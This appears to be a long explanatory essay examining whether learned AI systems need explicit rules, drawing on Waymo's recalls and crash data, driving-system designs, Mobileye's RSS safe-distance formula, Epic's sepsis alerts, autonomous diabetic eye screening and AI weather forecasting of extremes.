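The cars had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025, a software release changed how the cars predicted other road users' movements. After that, a car that had detected a school bus and correctly stopped for it would sometimes wrongly calculate that it was in the bus's way. The feature would then override the stop and send the car past the bus. A person would know that a bus with its stop arm out is not waiting for the road to clear, because children may be crossing.

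This is evidence that adding rules is not enough to make a system safe, since both rules were sensible and the system failed at deciding which applied. Waymo does not identify which of these functions it trained and which its engineers wrote, so the case does not show whether learning or programming was at fault.

Waymo installed a correction in all affected cars by 17 November 2025. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. In an email to the company, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) cited 19 violations that the school district had documented in Austin alone. Topka also asked whether Waymo had stopped driving when children were going to and from school, as the district had requested.

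NHTSA is now investigating whether Waymo's correction worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its* gives the opening date as 6 November 2026 and the number of vehicles as 2,895. Most of the reported violations came after the correction, so the problem persists. The correction may still have helped, because the period after it is much longer than the period before it. If, for example, 40 percent of the violations had happened in the two months before the correction and 60 percent in the twelve months after it, the monthly number would have fallen by three-quarters, even though the fleet was growing. A proper test would need the number of times Waymo's cars met a stopped school bus in each period, which the public documents do not include.

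### Police hand signals

The November recalls also covered a failure to keep obeying a police officer. Press accounts of Waymo's filing provide the best available details. On 8 May 2026, officers were directing traffic by hand at an intersection when one of them signalled a Waymo to stop, and it did. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, crossing traffic then hid the officer, the intersection appeared clear, and the car moved forward into a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November.

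The car had recognised the officer and interpreted the signal correctly, but it lacked a record that the order still applied after the officer had disappeared from view. Of the four cases, this one most clearly supports adding an explicit component, since a program could easily store the command and keep the car stopped until an officer cancelled it. A learned system could also do this if it retained information from earlier moments. The press accounts do not explain how Waymo's software represented the order, or how the update changed it.

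### Why the crash rates barely reflect these failures

Most of these events are not counted in the figures that make Waymo look so safe. The comparison excludes freeways, where the construction-zone incidents took place, and it counts only crashes, so it leaves out cases where a car passed a school bus without hitting anyone. If one of the faults had caused a fourth serious-injury crash on a surface street, the reduction would have fallen only from 95 to 93 percent.

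The failures also cast doubt on the confidence interval, which assumes that crashes happen independently. Unlike human drivers, the cars in a fleet run nearly the same software, so they can share a fault. Seven Waymos entered closed lanes in the Bay Area on a single day, and one update gave thousands of cars the school-bus fault. A new version could therefore cause several serious crashes before anyone noticed the pattern. The 271.3 million miles combine many versions, so a good average does not guarantee that the next version will be as safe.

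The record on surface streets is strong evidence that driverless cars do not cause more serious harm than human drivers. Marcus's warning about outliers still fits the four failures well. People also sometimes drive into floods and past school buses, but few would drive on just because a passing truck had hidden the police officer who told them to stop. Waymo's cars contain both learned and hand-written parts, so neither the low crash rate nor the failures can be attributed to learning alone.

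### Tesla, Zoox and other operators

Outsiders can't calculate a similar record for the other companies because federal rules require operators to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo volunteers its mileage. From 2021 to 2024, IIHS counted 50 crashes serious enough to report to the police for Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, and 10 for Amazon's Zoox. These counts include supervised test drives. If Zoox's cars had driven 2 million miles, their rate would be 5 crashes per million miles, about four times Waymo's, but at 20 million miles it would be 0.5, less than half of Waymo's. Waymo's own crash count can also mislead when mileage is ignored. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo's accidents in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as it added cars, while its crash rate per million miles was falling.

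Some early mileage data for Cruise is available from California's regulators. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often per mile than Waymo's in San Francisco. But Cruise had reported only about three-quarters of a million driverless miles and Waymo about one million, and these early figures don't show how safe today's cars are. The result is mainly a reason not to treat Waymo's safety record as that of driverless cars in general.

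Another method does not use mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every operator that reports to NHTSA and compares the mix of crash types with the mix among human drivers. This can show, for example, that intersection crashes make up an unusually small share of the total. It cannot show whether the total is high or low, because an operator with ten times as many crashes of every type would have the same mix.

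There is even less public evidence on Tesla's driverless service. Like Waymo and Zoox, Tesla claims that its technology is safer than a human driver, but it does not publish the driverless mileage needed to check this. The Los Angeles Times notes that NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after the vehicle's launch in Austin, which is too early to indicate anything about its crash rate. Data from Teslas with a person at the wheel cannot show how safe the driverless service is, because the driver must watch the road and take over when necessary, as happened with the hand-held stop sign in Marcus's example. A low crash rate might be due to the driver, while a high one might come from drivers who trusted the software and stopped paying attention.

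## What are driverless systems built from, and does the design explain their record?

Waymo's crash rates and recalls apply to whole cars, each of which combines cameras, lasers, maps, several neural networks and a separate safety check. The company has outlined how these parts fit together. Tesla and the London company Wayve argue that one large network can drive with far fewer other components. If one of these designs were clearly safer on the road, that would be good evidence about whether driving needs explicit rules as well as learning.

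### From sensors to a path

Waymo's cars carry three types of sensor. Cameras read signs and the colours of traffic lights, lidar measures distance and shape by bouncing laser light off objects, and radar tracks speed and still works in heavy rain, fog or dust. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, a network called the sensor fusion encoder combines their data over time. It produces an explicit list of objects, such as vehicles and pedestrians, along with embeddings, which are long rows of numbers whose format the network learns in training. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* suggests that the numbers for a pedestrian might record the position of the head, arms and legs, details that a programmer's list could easily leave out.

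A second network, a vision-language model that Waymo trained using Google's Gemini, checks the camera images for rare situations. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, the model can signal that the car should turn round or take another route, even if the next lane is clear. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* says that such models are too slow for real-time control and have a poor sense of space. The model therefore only gives hints, and the faster encoder handles sudden events such as a child appearing from behind a parked car.

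Both networks feed a third, the World Decoder, which predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the car. During training, back-propagation carries the error in the decoder's output back into the other two networks, which trains them to pass on the information useful to the decoder. Waymo also keeps the explicit objects and a roadgraph, a description of the road layout, alongside the embeddings. It uses the objects and roadgraph to check paths, run simulations efficiently and grade the car's driving. The full networks are too big to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller ones to imitate them.

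The cars also have high-definition maps, which Waymo prepares before it offers rides in an area. The software treats the map as one more input, so it can focus on what has changed, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign. If the map is out of date and shows a closed ramp as open, the car depends on its sensors to detect the closure.

Two more systems, a simulator and a critic, work away from the road. The simulator lets the driving software practise in scenes where other traffic reacts to what it does. Waymo built the latest version of the simulator on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D environments, and can use it to simulate what would have happened if a car had driven on instead of yielding. The critic searches recordings of real and simulated driving for poor behaviour. Engineers then generate better responses, retrain the software on them and test the result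 in the simulator.

Waymo says without a good critic, the driving software would be "grading its own homework". But the company derives the driver, the simulator and the critic from the same underlying model, so all three could share a blind spot. Simulating a rare event doesn't guarantee the car will handle it. One of Waymo's demonstration scenes shows a flooded suburban street, and in April 2026 one of its cars drove into a flood in San Antonio.

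### The program that checks each path

A separate validation layer in the car checks every path that the networks propose against physical constraints and traffic laws. In August 2026, Waymo called this layer "AI-based". Its techniques include reinforcement learning, which is training by reward and penalty, and reasoning inspired by generative AI. The layer acts as a backstop if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision.

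This description fits at least two designs. In one, learned networks predict where every car and pedestrian will be in the next few seconds, and ordinary program code calculates whether the planned path comes too close to any of them or requires impossibly hard braking. Engineers can read and change the limits in that code. In the other, Waymo trains a network to reject bad paths by penalising it whenever it accepts a path with a violation. The law then affects the training, but only the trained network checks paths in the car, and it may fail in an unfamiliar scene.

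The real layer may combine the two designs. A limit on braking is easy to write as an inequality, but a duty to give way to a pedestrian who is about to cross is much harder, because the system first has to judge what the pedestrian intends. Only the first design clearly contains a symbolic component, so Waymo's description is not enough to treat its cars as evidence for or against the claim that safe driving needs one.

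The layer did not keep Waymo's cars from passing stopped school buses, which traffic law forbids. Either the layer lacked that rule, it did not detect that the rule applied, or something else overrode it.

Waymo describes the layer as independent, but the World Decoder, which generates the paths, also produces signals for checking them. Like a radiologist checking an AI, the layer adds little if it misses the same things as the networks. Suppose the networks propose a dangerous path once every 10,000 miles and the layer misses 1 percent of these. If its misses are unrelated to the cause of the danger, a dangerous path gets through once every million miles. But suppose one dangerous path in ten occurs because the encoder missed an object, and the layer relies on the encoder's output. The layer then misses all of those and 1 percent of the rest, so a dangerous path gets through about once every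 92,000 miles, or about 11 times as often.

### The case for a single network

Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, gave the company's reasons for end-to-end driving in an October 2025 post, reproduced in qwagrox's *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*. One reason concerns the interfaces between perception, prediction and planning. Suppose the perception program reports only "pedestrian, standing at the kerb" both for someone waiting for the car to pass and for someone looking at a phone and about to step out. However good the planner is, it must treat them alike. If the whole system trains together, the error from a bad decision can be used to correct the part that reads the images, which can then learn to pass on where the pedestrian is looking.

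Elluswamy also argues that values are easier to learn from human driving than to write down. His example is a large puddle that a car can avoid only by entering the oncoming lane. This is normally dangerous, but here the driver can see that nothing is coming. The situations that rules for such trade-offs must cover multiply quickly, since ten yes-or-no conditions can combine in 1,024 ways and twenty in more than a million. A programmer would not need a separate rule for each combination, but would need to know which ones require an exception.

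The Tesla VP relies on data to handle unusual situations. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports that Tesla's cars generate the equivalent of 500 years of driving every day, from which the company selects the most useful examples. A single network also has the practical advantage of reaching decisions in a predictable amount of time.

Alex Kendall, who founded Wayve, puts more weight on adapting to new places. He said in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that no training set will contain everything a car encounters, so the system must reason about new events. Journalists rode in Wayve's car in Tokyo four months after the company first drove there, in a Nissan that was also new to it. Kendall also says Wayve's cars learned to edge forward at blind turns until they could see. He thinks combining a rule-based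 system with a learned one often produces "the worst of both worlds", or at least extra cost and complexity.

These arguments are good reasons to train the parts of a system together, and Waymo accepts most of them. Its co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov told Understanding AI that engineers cannot list a set of variables sufficient for driving well. The arguments are weaker reasons to leave out a final check, because a system can pass rich embeddings between its networks and still test the resulting path. The Tokyo demonstration also does not show how often the car would have crashed without a human supervisor.

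### Waymo's objections

Waymo has tried the simpler design. *EMMA* (2024) describes a research model built on Gemini that used camera images and the car's recent motion to plan a path. Waymo's researchers found that the model reasoned poorly about space and needed a lot of computing power. Dolgov says such a design is easy to start with but "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale.

Waymo's main objection to a single network is that engineers can't easily find out why it made a mistake or show that it is safe. With separate parts, they can compare the encoder's list of objects with what was actually in the scene. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, adds that even the largest models hallucinate and that a car can't undo a mistake by trying again. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, he says that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the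 company's safety bar at the scale it operates. His claim would be important evidence if Waymo published the tests behind it. Axios notes that the standards Waymo recommends would also favour the company with the longest record.

The designs differ less than the companies' descriptions of them. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo says that "end-to-end" refers to a way of training, which a system with several modules can also use. Kendall says that Wayve can't just add data and hope that hallucinations go away. The company's diagram also includes a "safety expert sub-system" that Understanding AI could find no details about. Researchers use "end-to-end" loosely too. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) classifies three well-known systems that are usually called end-to-end as close to hybrids, because their training includes separate goals for perception.

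### A safe distance written as a formula

Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, has published a set of driving rules whose every step outsiders can inspect. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, call it Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. It turns five common-sense rules into mathematics:

1. Do not hit the car in front.
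2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Do not take the right of way if others do not give it.
4. Be careful where visibility is limited.
5. Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

The aim is for the car never to cause an accident. No rule can keep it out of all accidents, because a car surrounded by other cars on a motorway cannot stop them from hitting it.

The first rule requires a minimum following distance. Let v_r be the speed of the rear car, v_f the speed of the front car and ρ the rear car's response time. In the worst case, the front car suddenly brakes as hard as a_max,brake, while the rear car accelerates at a_max,accel until it responds and then brakes at only a_min,brake. The rear car needs a gap of

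d = v_r·ρ + ½·a_max,accel·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a_max,accel)² / (2·a_min,brake) − v_f² / (2·a_max,brake)

or zero if the result is negative. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it responds, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

Take two cars at 20 metres per second, about 45 mph. Assume a response time of half a second, acceleration of up to 2 m/s², braking of at least 4 m/s² by the rear car and braking of at most 8 m/s² by the front car. The distance is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

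| Assumption | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| As above | 40 m |
| The front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 45 m |
| The rear car always brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 22 m |
| The response takes 1.5 seconds | 73 m |
| The front car is standing still | 65 m |

The proof that a car following this rule never hits the one in front covers each moment when the gap becomes shorter than the safe distance, because a collision can happen only after the gap has become too short. At that moment the rear car must begin its response, and the formula guarantees enough room to stop or restore the gap. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) checked this part of RSS with a theorem prover, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, and extended the guarantee to working code.

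The guarantee no longer holds if the front car brakes harder than the assumed maximum, a_max,brake. If engineers set that maximum extremely high, the car must treat every moving vehicle as though it were standing still, and traffic cannot flow normally. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to choose the assumed values.

The proof also depends on the car measuring the distance and both speeds correctly. If its sensors measure a stationary vehicle's speed as 20 metres per second, the program will accept a gap of 40 metres when the car needs 65. The car will then hit the vehicle unless it brakes harder than the formula assumes. If the sensors miss the vehicle, the program will not calculate a safe distance for it.

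Mobileye relies on redundancy, with at least two independent subsystems to detect any object. If each subsystem makes a dangerous error once in about 32,000 hours, and the errors are independent, both will err in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. Engineers could test each subsystem separately with a manageable amount of data, whereas proving the combined rate by driving would take roughly 30 billion miles. But fog or an unusual object may make both subsystems fail at once, as in the validation layer example.

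RSS has no rules for floods, road works or school buses, so it would have prevented few of the failures that led to Waymo's recalls. Its fourth rule is relevant to the car that failed to retain a police officer's signal, because that car drove into a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. RSS could work with any planner, learned or not, because it restricts the car's actions without specifying how the planner selects them.

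### Removing one part at a time

Researchers can measure what a part contributes by removing it and leaving everything else alone. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Lao Siji* with a driving network they adapted from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program. An explicit rule sets the car's speed to the lowest of three limits, one of which depends on the vehicle ahead. When the researchers removed that limit, the car caused front collisions in 76 of 433 simulated scenes based on real drives, up from 15.

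This is the clearest published evidence that an explicit rule can make a learned driving system safer, but it does not show that the rule was necessary. The researchers trained the network to correct its steering but never gave it a target for slowing down, and they did not test whether it could learn to brake. A competing network trained in the same simulator drove without such a rule and caused 31 front collisions. The rule also relies on a learned estimate of the position and speed of the vehicle ahead.

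Hiratsuka, Takada and Kawano (2026), in *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking*, added a braking rule to a finished network. A learned detector finds obstacles in the camera image, and a program calculates the braking needed to avoid them. The formula is c²/(2g), where c is the closing speed and g is the gap after allowing for a 0.4-second delay and a 2.5-metre margin. The program brakes if the result is above 3 m/s². For example, if the car is closing at 10 metres per second on something 20 metres away, g is 13.5 metres and the required braking is 3.7 m/s², so the program brakes.

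Across 150 scenes, the average number in which the car was at fault for a collision fell from 34 to 11. Hiratsuka and colleagues had tuned the rule on the same scenes, so it would probably help less elsewhere. In the first set of runs, scenes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind rose from 15 to 25. Part of this increase may come from the simulator, where the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements and don't brake when the car does. The rule also caused collisions in three scenes that the network had completed with full marks without it.

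In *SafetyNet*, Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021) added a rule-based fallback to a learned planner and reported 95 percent fewer collisions than with the planner alone. They also tested the system in a car on the streets of downtown San Francisco.

All three rules deal with ordinary dangers, and the rules in the two 2026 tests are mainly meant to prevent the car from hitting whatever is ahead. Marcus's argument is about rare situations, and none of these experiments tested whether explicit rules help with a hidden police officer or a lane closed by cones.

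The evidence on sensors is less consistent. In *AppleVLM* (2026), removing lidar reduced a driving model's score from 59.2 to 33.6, almost as much as removing the camera images, which reduced it to 29.8. *PRIX* (2025) presents a camera-only model that rivals the best models with several sensors. These results are compatible, because a model built around lidar may depend on it while another learns to drive without it. Thirumalai says that visibility was far better with all three sensors in Waymo's own comparison, but the company has not published the figures.

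NAVSIM, a popular benchmark, makes such comparisons even harder to interpret. It scores planned paths on recorded drives, so the car's decisions don't change what happens next. The camera-only version of the model in *MOJITO* (2026) scores 86.8 on it. But in *Driving on Memory* (2026), a planner that received a detailed map and the car's own motion, with no view of the traffic, scored 86.6. The same planner scored 93.7 with cameras. When Gao and colleagues tested the camera version in their simulator, it scored zero in 217 of the 433 scenes. It had not trained on the simulator's images, which may explain some of the failures.

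Maps matter in some models and hardly at all in others. *Goal-Based Vision-Language Driving* (2025) reports a 7 percent lower success rate without the high-definition map, and a 12 percent loss when the model trained on only a quarter of the data. In *Exploring the Causality of End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024), blanking out the map, stop-sign or obstacle inputs made no significant difference, while taking away guidance about the destination cut the score from 95.30 to as little as 20.64. The network also received a general view of the scene from above, which probably showed the obstacles, so this result does not mean that a car can ignore them.

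### Why the companies' records cannot settle it

Waymo, Tesla and Wayve differ in many ways besides their networks. Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* describes Tesla's Cybercab as having eight cameras but no lidar or radar. Wayve supplies carmakers, so its sensors vary from car to car. IoT Insider reports that Wayve's first passengers in London, who book through Uber, ride with a licensed driver who supervises the system.

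| | Waymo | Tesla | Wayve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Cameras, lidar and radar | Cameras | Cameras, in some cars with radar and lidar |
| Maps | High-definition maps | Navigation maps | No high-definition maps required |
| Passenger service | Driverless in several American cities | Began in Austin in 2025 with safety monitors | Supervised rides in London |

The companies may also differ in how often staff help a car remotely, and Waymo has been working on driverless cars since 2009. Even with only two options each for design, sensors, maps, operating area, remote help and experience, there are 64 possible combinations. These companies represent three of them, and only Waymo publishes the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. If Tesla's driverless cars turned out to crash more often than Waymo's, the cause could be the lack of lidar, the streets they drive on, Tesla's shorter experience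 or the design of the network.

Waymo's record shows that its combination of parts can drive with few serious crashes, but not which parts are necessary. The company could find out part of this by running its software through the same simulated scenes with and without the validation layer, and publishing the number of collisions in each case. To test Marcus's claim, it would have to include scenes with floods, closed lanes and police officers, and make a second comparison in which a learned check, trained for the same job, replaces the layer's explicit limits.

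## What do sepsis alerts, eye screening and weather forecasting show?

Self-driving car companies publish too little for outsiders to compare their designs. Researchers have much better data on hospital alerts for sepsis, eye screening for people with diabetes, and weather forecasting. All three fields use systems that learned from past cases, but their results have been very different.

### Sepsis alerts

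Sepsis is a runaway response to infection that damages the patient's own organs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* links each hour of delay in treatment to a 4 percent increase in mortality, so an early warning could save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, released the Epic Sepsis Model. It was a logistic regression, which multiplies each item in the patient's record by a weight and converts the total into a risk score. This is far simpler than deep learning, but the weights still come from training.

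Hundreds of American hospitals installed Epic's sepsis model. Several studies, including a 2021 external validation by Andrew Wong and colleagues in JAMA Internal Medicine, found it poor at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combines three such studies and finds an AUC of 0.65, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Results also varied greatly between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

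Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own past patients. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems after the switch. The new version had AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one, which still ran silently in the background. For the table, the researchers set the alert threshold at each site so that the model caught 60 percent of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

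| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before onset | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Share of all sepsis cases caught | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

The model gives no reliable score in the first hour until a blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who already had sepsis by then. These patients made up 10 to 30 percent of sepsis cases. The last row is calculated by counting them as missed.

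MetroHealth had the best AUC, but a smaller share of its flagged patients had sepsis than in Oregon, because sepsis was rarer at MetroHealth. Catching 60 percent of cases required a threshold of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or get too many alerts.

The model recalculates its score every 15 minutes. Even with a good threshold, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that begins within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces their number but does not make the remaining ones more accurate. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts saved lives. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version of the model, and more than 100 organisations still used the first.

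### How treatment decisions leak into the data

The first version used antibiotic orders as one of its inputs. When a doctor suspects an infection and orders antibiotics, the order raises the score, and she then gets an alert about something she already suspects. This can look like a successful prediction in the records, because the patient may not meet the formal criteria for sepsis until some hours later. Suppose 100 patients develop sepsis and the model flags 60 of them beforehand. If doctors had already ordered antibiotics for 40 of those 60, the model's sensitivity is still 60 percent, but only 20 of the alerts gave doctors new information.

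A fairer test counts only predictions made before doctors acted. Wong and colleagues moved the cut-off for counting predictions to the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, whichever came earliest. The second version's AUC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03, so most of its performance did not depend on doctors acting first.

Treatment also affects the definition of a correct answer. Under the criteria the researchers used, a patient has sepsis if there is organ damage around the time of a suspected infection, and the evidence of suspicion is a culture plus at least two doses of antibiotics. If the model flags a patient whose sepsis the doctors never recognise, the alert therefore counts as a false alarm. An alert can also prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that later make it count as correct. Sepsis rates did not change after the new version arrived, which suggests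 that this second effect was small. (Treatment also alters what happens to the patient, which makes it hard to learn from records who would have become ill without it.)

The new version still uses data on the medication a patient has received, though Wong and colleagues write that it addressed the earlier concerns about method. Epic changed the algorithm, the definition of sepsis and the training data together, so nobody can tell which change helped most. None of the documented changes added causal knowledge or medical rules to the model. But people needed some causal understanding of hospitals to see why an antibiotic order is a misleading clue.

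### Eye screening without a doctor

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, and yearly screening catches the damage before the patient loses sight. IDx-DR, a program now called LumineticsCore, has done this screening without a doctor since the FDA authorised it in 2018. The evidence for authorisation came from *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, which enrolled 900 people at primary care clinics who had diabetes but no history of diabetic eye disease. After standardised training, clinic staff photographed the patients' retinas for the program to assess. The trial compared the program's results with those of a specialist reading centre, which used more detailed photographs and scans of the same patients.

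The trial's designers set the targets in advance. Sensitivity had to exceed 85 percent and was 87.2 percent (95 percent confidence interval 81.8 to 91.2). Specificity had to exceed 82.5 percent and was 90.7 percent. The program could use the images of 96.1 percent of patients. The sensitivity estimate is only just above its target, and the true figure could be below it. Of the 198 participants with more than mild disease, the program missed about 25. These rates imply that about 75 percent of its positive results were right and about one in 24 negative results was wrong.

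Its use since then is harder to assess. The figure of more than 1,000 clinics cited in *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* comes from the manufacturer. A competitor, EyeArt, obtained FDA clearance in 2020. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* reports a sensitivity of 95.7 percent for EyeArt across 30,405 screening episodes in England, though that figure leaves out false alarms. The same paper describes a randomised trial in which autonomous screening raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed an eye examination to 100 percent. Higher attendance may be the greatest benefit, since a fairly accurate test can prevent more blindness than an excellent one if more patients take it. Newer programs are still in trials. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, tested one called AEYE-DS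 on more than 1,200 patients, although most of the researchers work for its maker.

Several features of the task make it easier to do without a doctor. LumineticsCore answers one yes-or-no question about people already known to have diabetes. Unlike a report that a chest X-ray is normal, a negative result from LumineticsCore does not cover other diseases.

The program is also paired with one model of camera, which avoids much of the trouble that the retina networks of D'Amour and colleagues had with an unfamiliar camera. The maker of LumineticsCore has since developed a version for a cheaper handheld camera, which takes one picture per eye with less contrast and shows less of the retina. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes the new study that this version required, which took place at eight primary care sites. A separate program checks the quality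 of each image.

Finally, a positive result sends the patient to an eye specialist, who makes the diagnosis, so a false alarm leads to an unnecessary appointment. A missed case is more serious, but the disease usually progresses slowly enough that a patient who returns for screening the next year can still be diagnosed in time, whereas sepsis can kill within hours.

### Learned and physics-based weather forecasts

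Conventional weather models divide the atmosphere into a grid and use physical equations to calculate, step by step, how air, heat and moisture will move. They are symbolic models because their equations act on named quantities, and causal models because they can predict what a change such as a warmer ocean would do. The leading example comes from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which produces a single detailed forecast called HRES and an ensemble of about 50 forecasts that start from slightly different conditions.

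A purely learned model has no such equations. It takes the state of the atmosphere at one moment, predicts the state six or twelve hours later, and uses that prediction as the input for the next step. Once trained, it can run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than a physics-based model. Learned models still depend on physics. Most train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model, and most also get their starting conditions from a physics-based system.

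Learned models now match or beat physics-based ones on most overall scores, according to the review *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026). Researchers disagree about how well learned models forecast record-breaking weather. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared HRES, a physics-based model, with learned models including GraphCast and Pangu-Weather on records from 2018 and 2020. HRES was more accurate on record heat, cold and wind at nearly all forecast ranges. The learned models' errors were larger when the weather broke the record by more, as though something limited how extreme their forecasts could be.

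Part of this gap comes from what the learned models are trained to do. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36 or 42 degrees, and the local record is 40. A model that minimises squared error will forecast the average, 39, which is below the record even though there is a 50% chance of breaking it.

| Forecast | Average squared error, all days | Squared error, record days only |
|---|---|---|
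| 39 degrees | 9 | 9 |
| 42 degrees | 18 | 0 |

The forecaster who always says 42 looks perfect when judged only on days when a record fell, because nobody counts the false alarms. Zhang and colleagues knew of this problem and also judged the models on occasions when the forecast itself exceeded the record. HRES still did better. But *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which Zhang also co-wrote, found that the ranking changed with the scoring method. The learned models' errors were mostly missed extremes, while those of HRES were mostly false alarms, and scoring methods differ in how heavily they penalise each.

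Newer learned models avoid the averaging problem by producing an ensemble of forecasts. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two of them, GenCast and FGN (also known as WeatherNext 2), with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. It used the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability of a record and o is 1 if the record happened and 0 if it did not. For forecasts three days ahead, GenCast scored 21 percent better than ECMWF's ensemble and FGN scored 24 percent better. Depending on how far ahead the forecast was made, 39 to 45 percent of heat records were hotter than every forecast in ECMWF's ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 percent for FGN.

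The result depends on what counts as the true temperature. ERA5 and ECMWF's starting data each contain more than 600,000 local heat records for 2022, but only 317,268 appear in both. The learned models had no consistent advantage when measured against ERA5. They did have one against readings from 5,778 weather stations, though it was smaller than in the original comparison. FGN's forecasts three days ahead were 10 percent better. The study covers one year and one variable, but it is good evidence that a model can forecast record heat well without physical equations.

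The results for cyclones are more mixed. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* that FGN predicted the location of storms better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for about 90 percent of 41 storms in 2025. But FGN and GenCast both underestimated the strongest winds, and the ensemble came closer. AI models may also be weaker on storms with unusual paths. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather generally predicted tracks better than physics-based models but did worse when storms turned suddenly, though Pangu-Weather is now several years old.

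### Training without the strongest cyclones

A local record may be ordinary weather somewhere else, so a learned model's training data may include plenty of similar cases. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, designed a stricter test. They trained a copy of FourCastNet, an early learned weather model, after removing every moment with a tropical cyclone of roughly Category 3 or above on the five-step hurricane scale. This removed a quarter of the training data. For comparison, they trained other copies on all the data, or on a set of the same reduced size that kept the strong storms. They then tested all the copies on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

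Only the copies trained on strong storms forecast the intensification fairly well. When Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 85 mph in a day in 2023, the other copies first forecast that it would weaken, and over five days they never predicted more than a moderate Category 3 storm. They also forecast weakening when they started from a storm stronger than any in their training data. Marcus's copying networks failed in a similar way, turning every odd number into an even one. All the copies scored about the same on ordinary weather, so the usual tests would not have revealed the fault.

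The model could apply some of what it learned from one ocean to another. Copies trained without strong storms from the western Pacific or the North Atlantic still forecast that storms there would intensify, presumably because their training data included similar storms elsewhere. Training on strong storms outside the tropics did not help, even though those storms have equally low air pressure, because different physical processes drive them.

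Sun and colleagues found a reason to doubt that physical constraints would solve the problem. In a real cyclone, the pressure gradient balances the forces from the rotation of the storm and the Earth. The forecasts violated this balance near the storm's centre whether or not the model had trained on strong storms, so the violation does not explain why only some copies failed. The team expects other learned models to have the same limitation, but it tested only FourCastNet. The models that forecasters use have trained on many strong cyclones, so the experiment is mainly a warning about storms stronger than any on record.

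### A hybrid of physics and learning

*Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (2023) introduced NeuralGCM, which combines both methods. A conventional program solves the equations for large-scale air movement, and neural networks calculate the remaining processes separately in each vertical column of air. Its ensemble forecasts scored better than those of the leading physics-based models of the time. Although its networks were trained on forecasts of only three days, it could also simulate several years of realistic weather when given sea temperatures.

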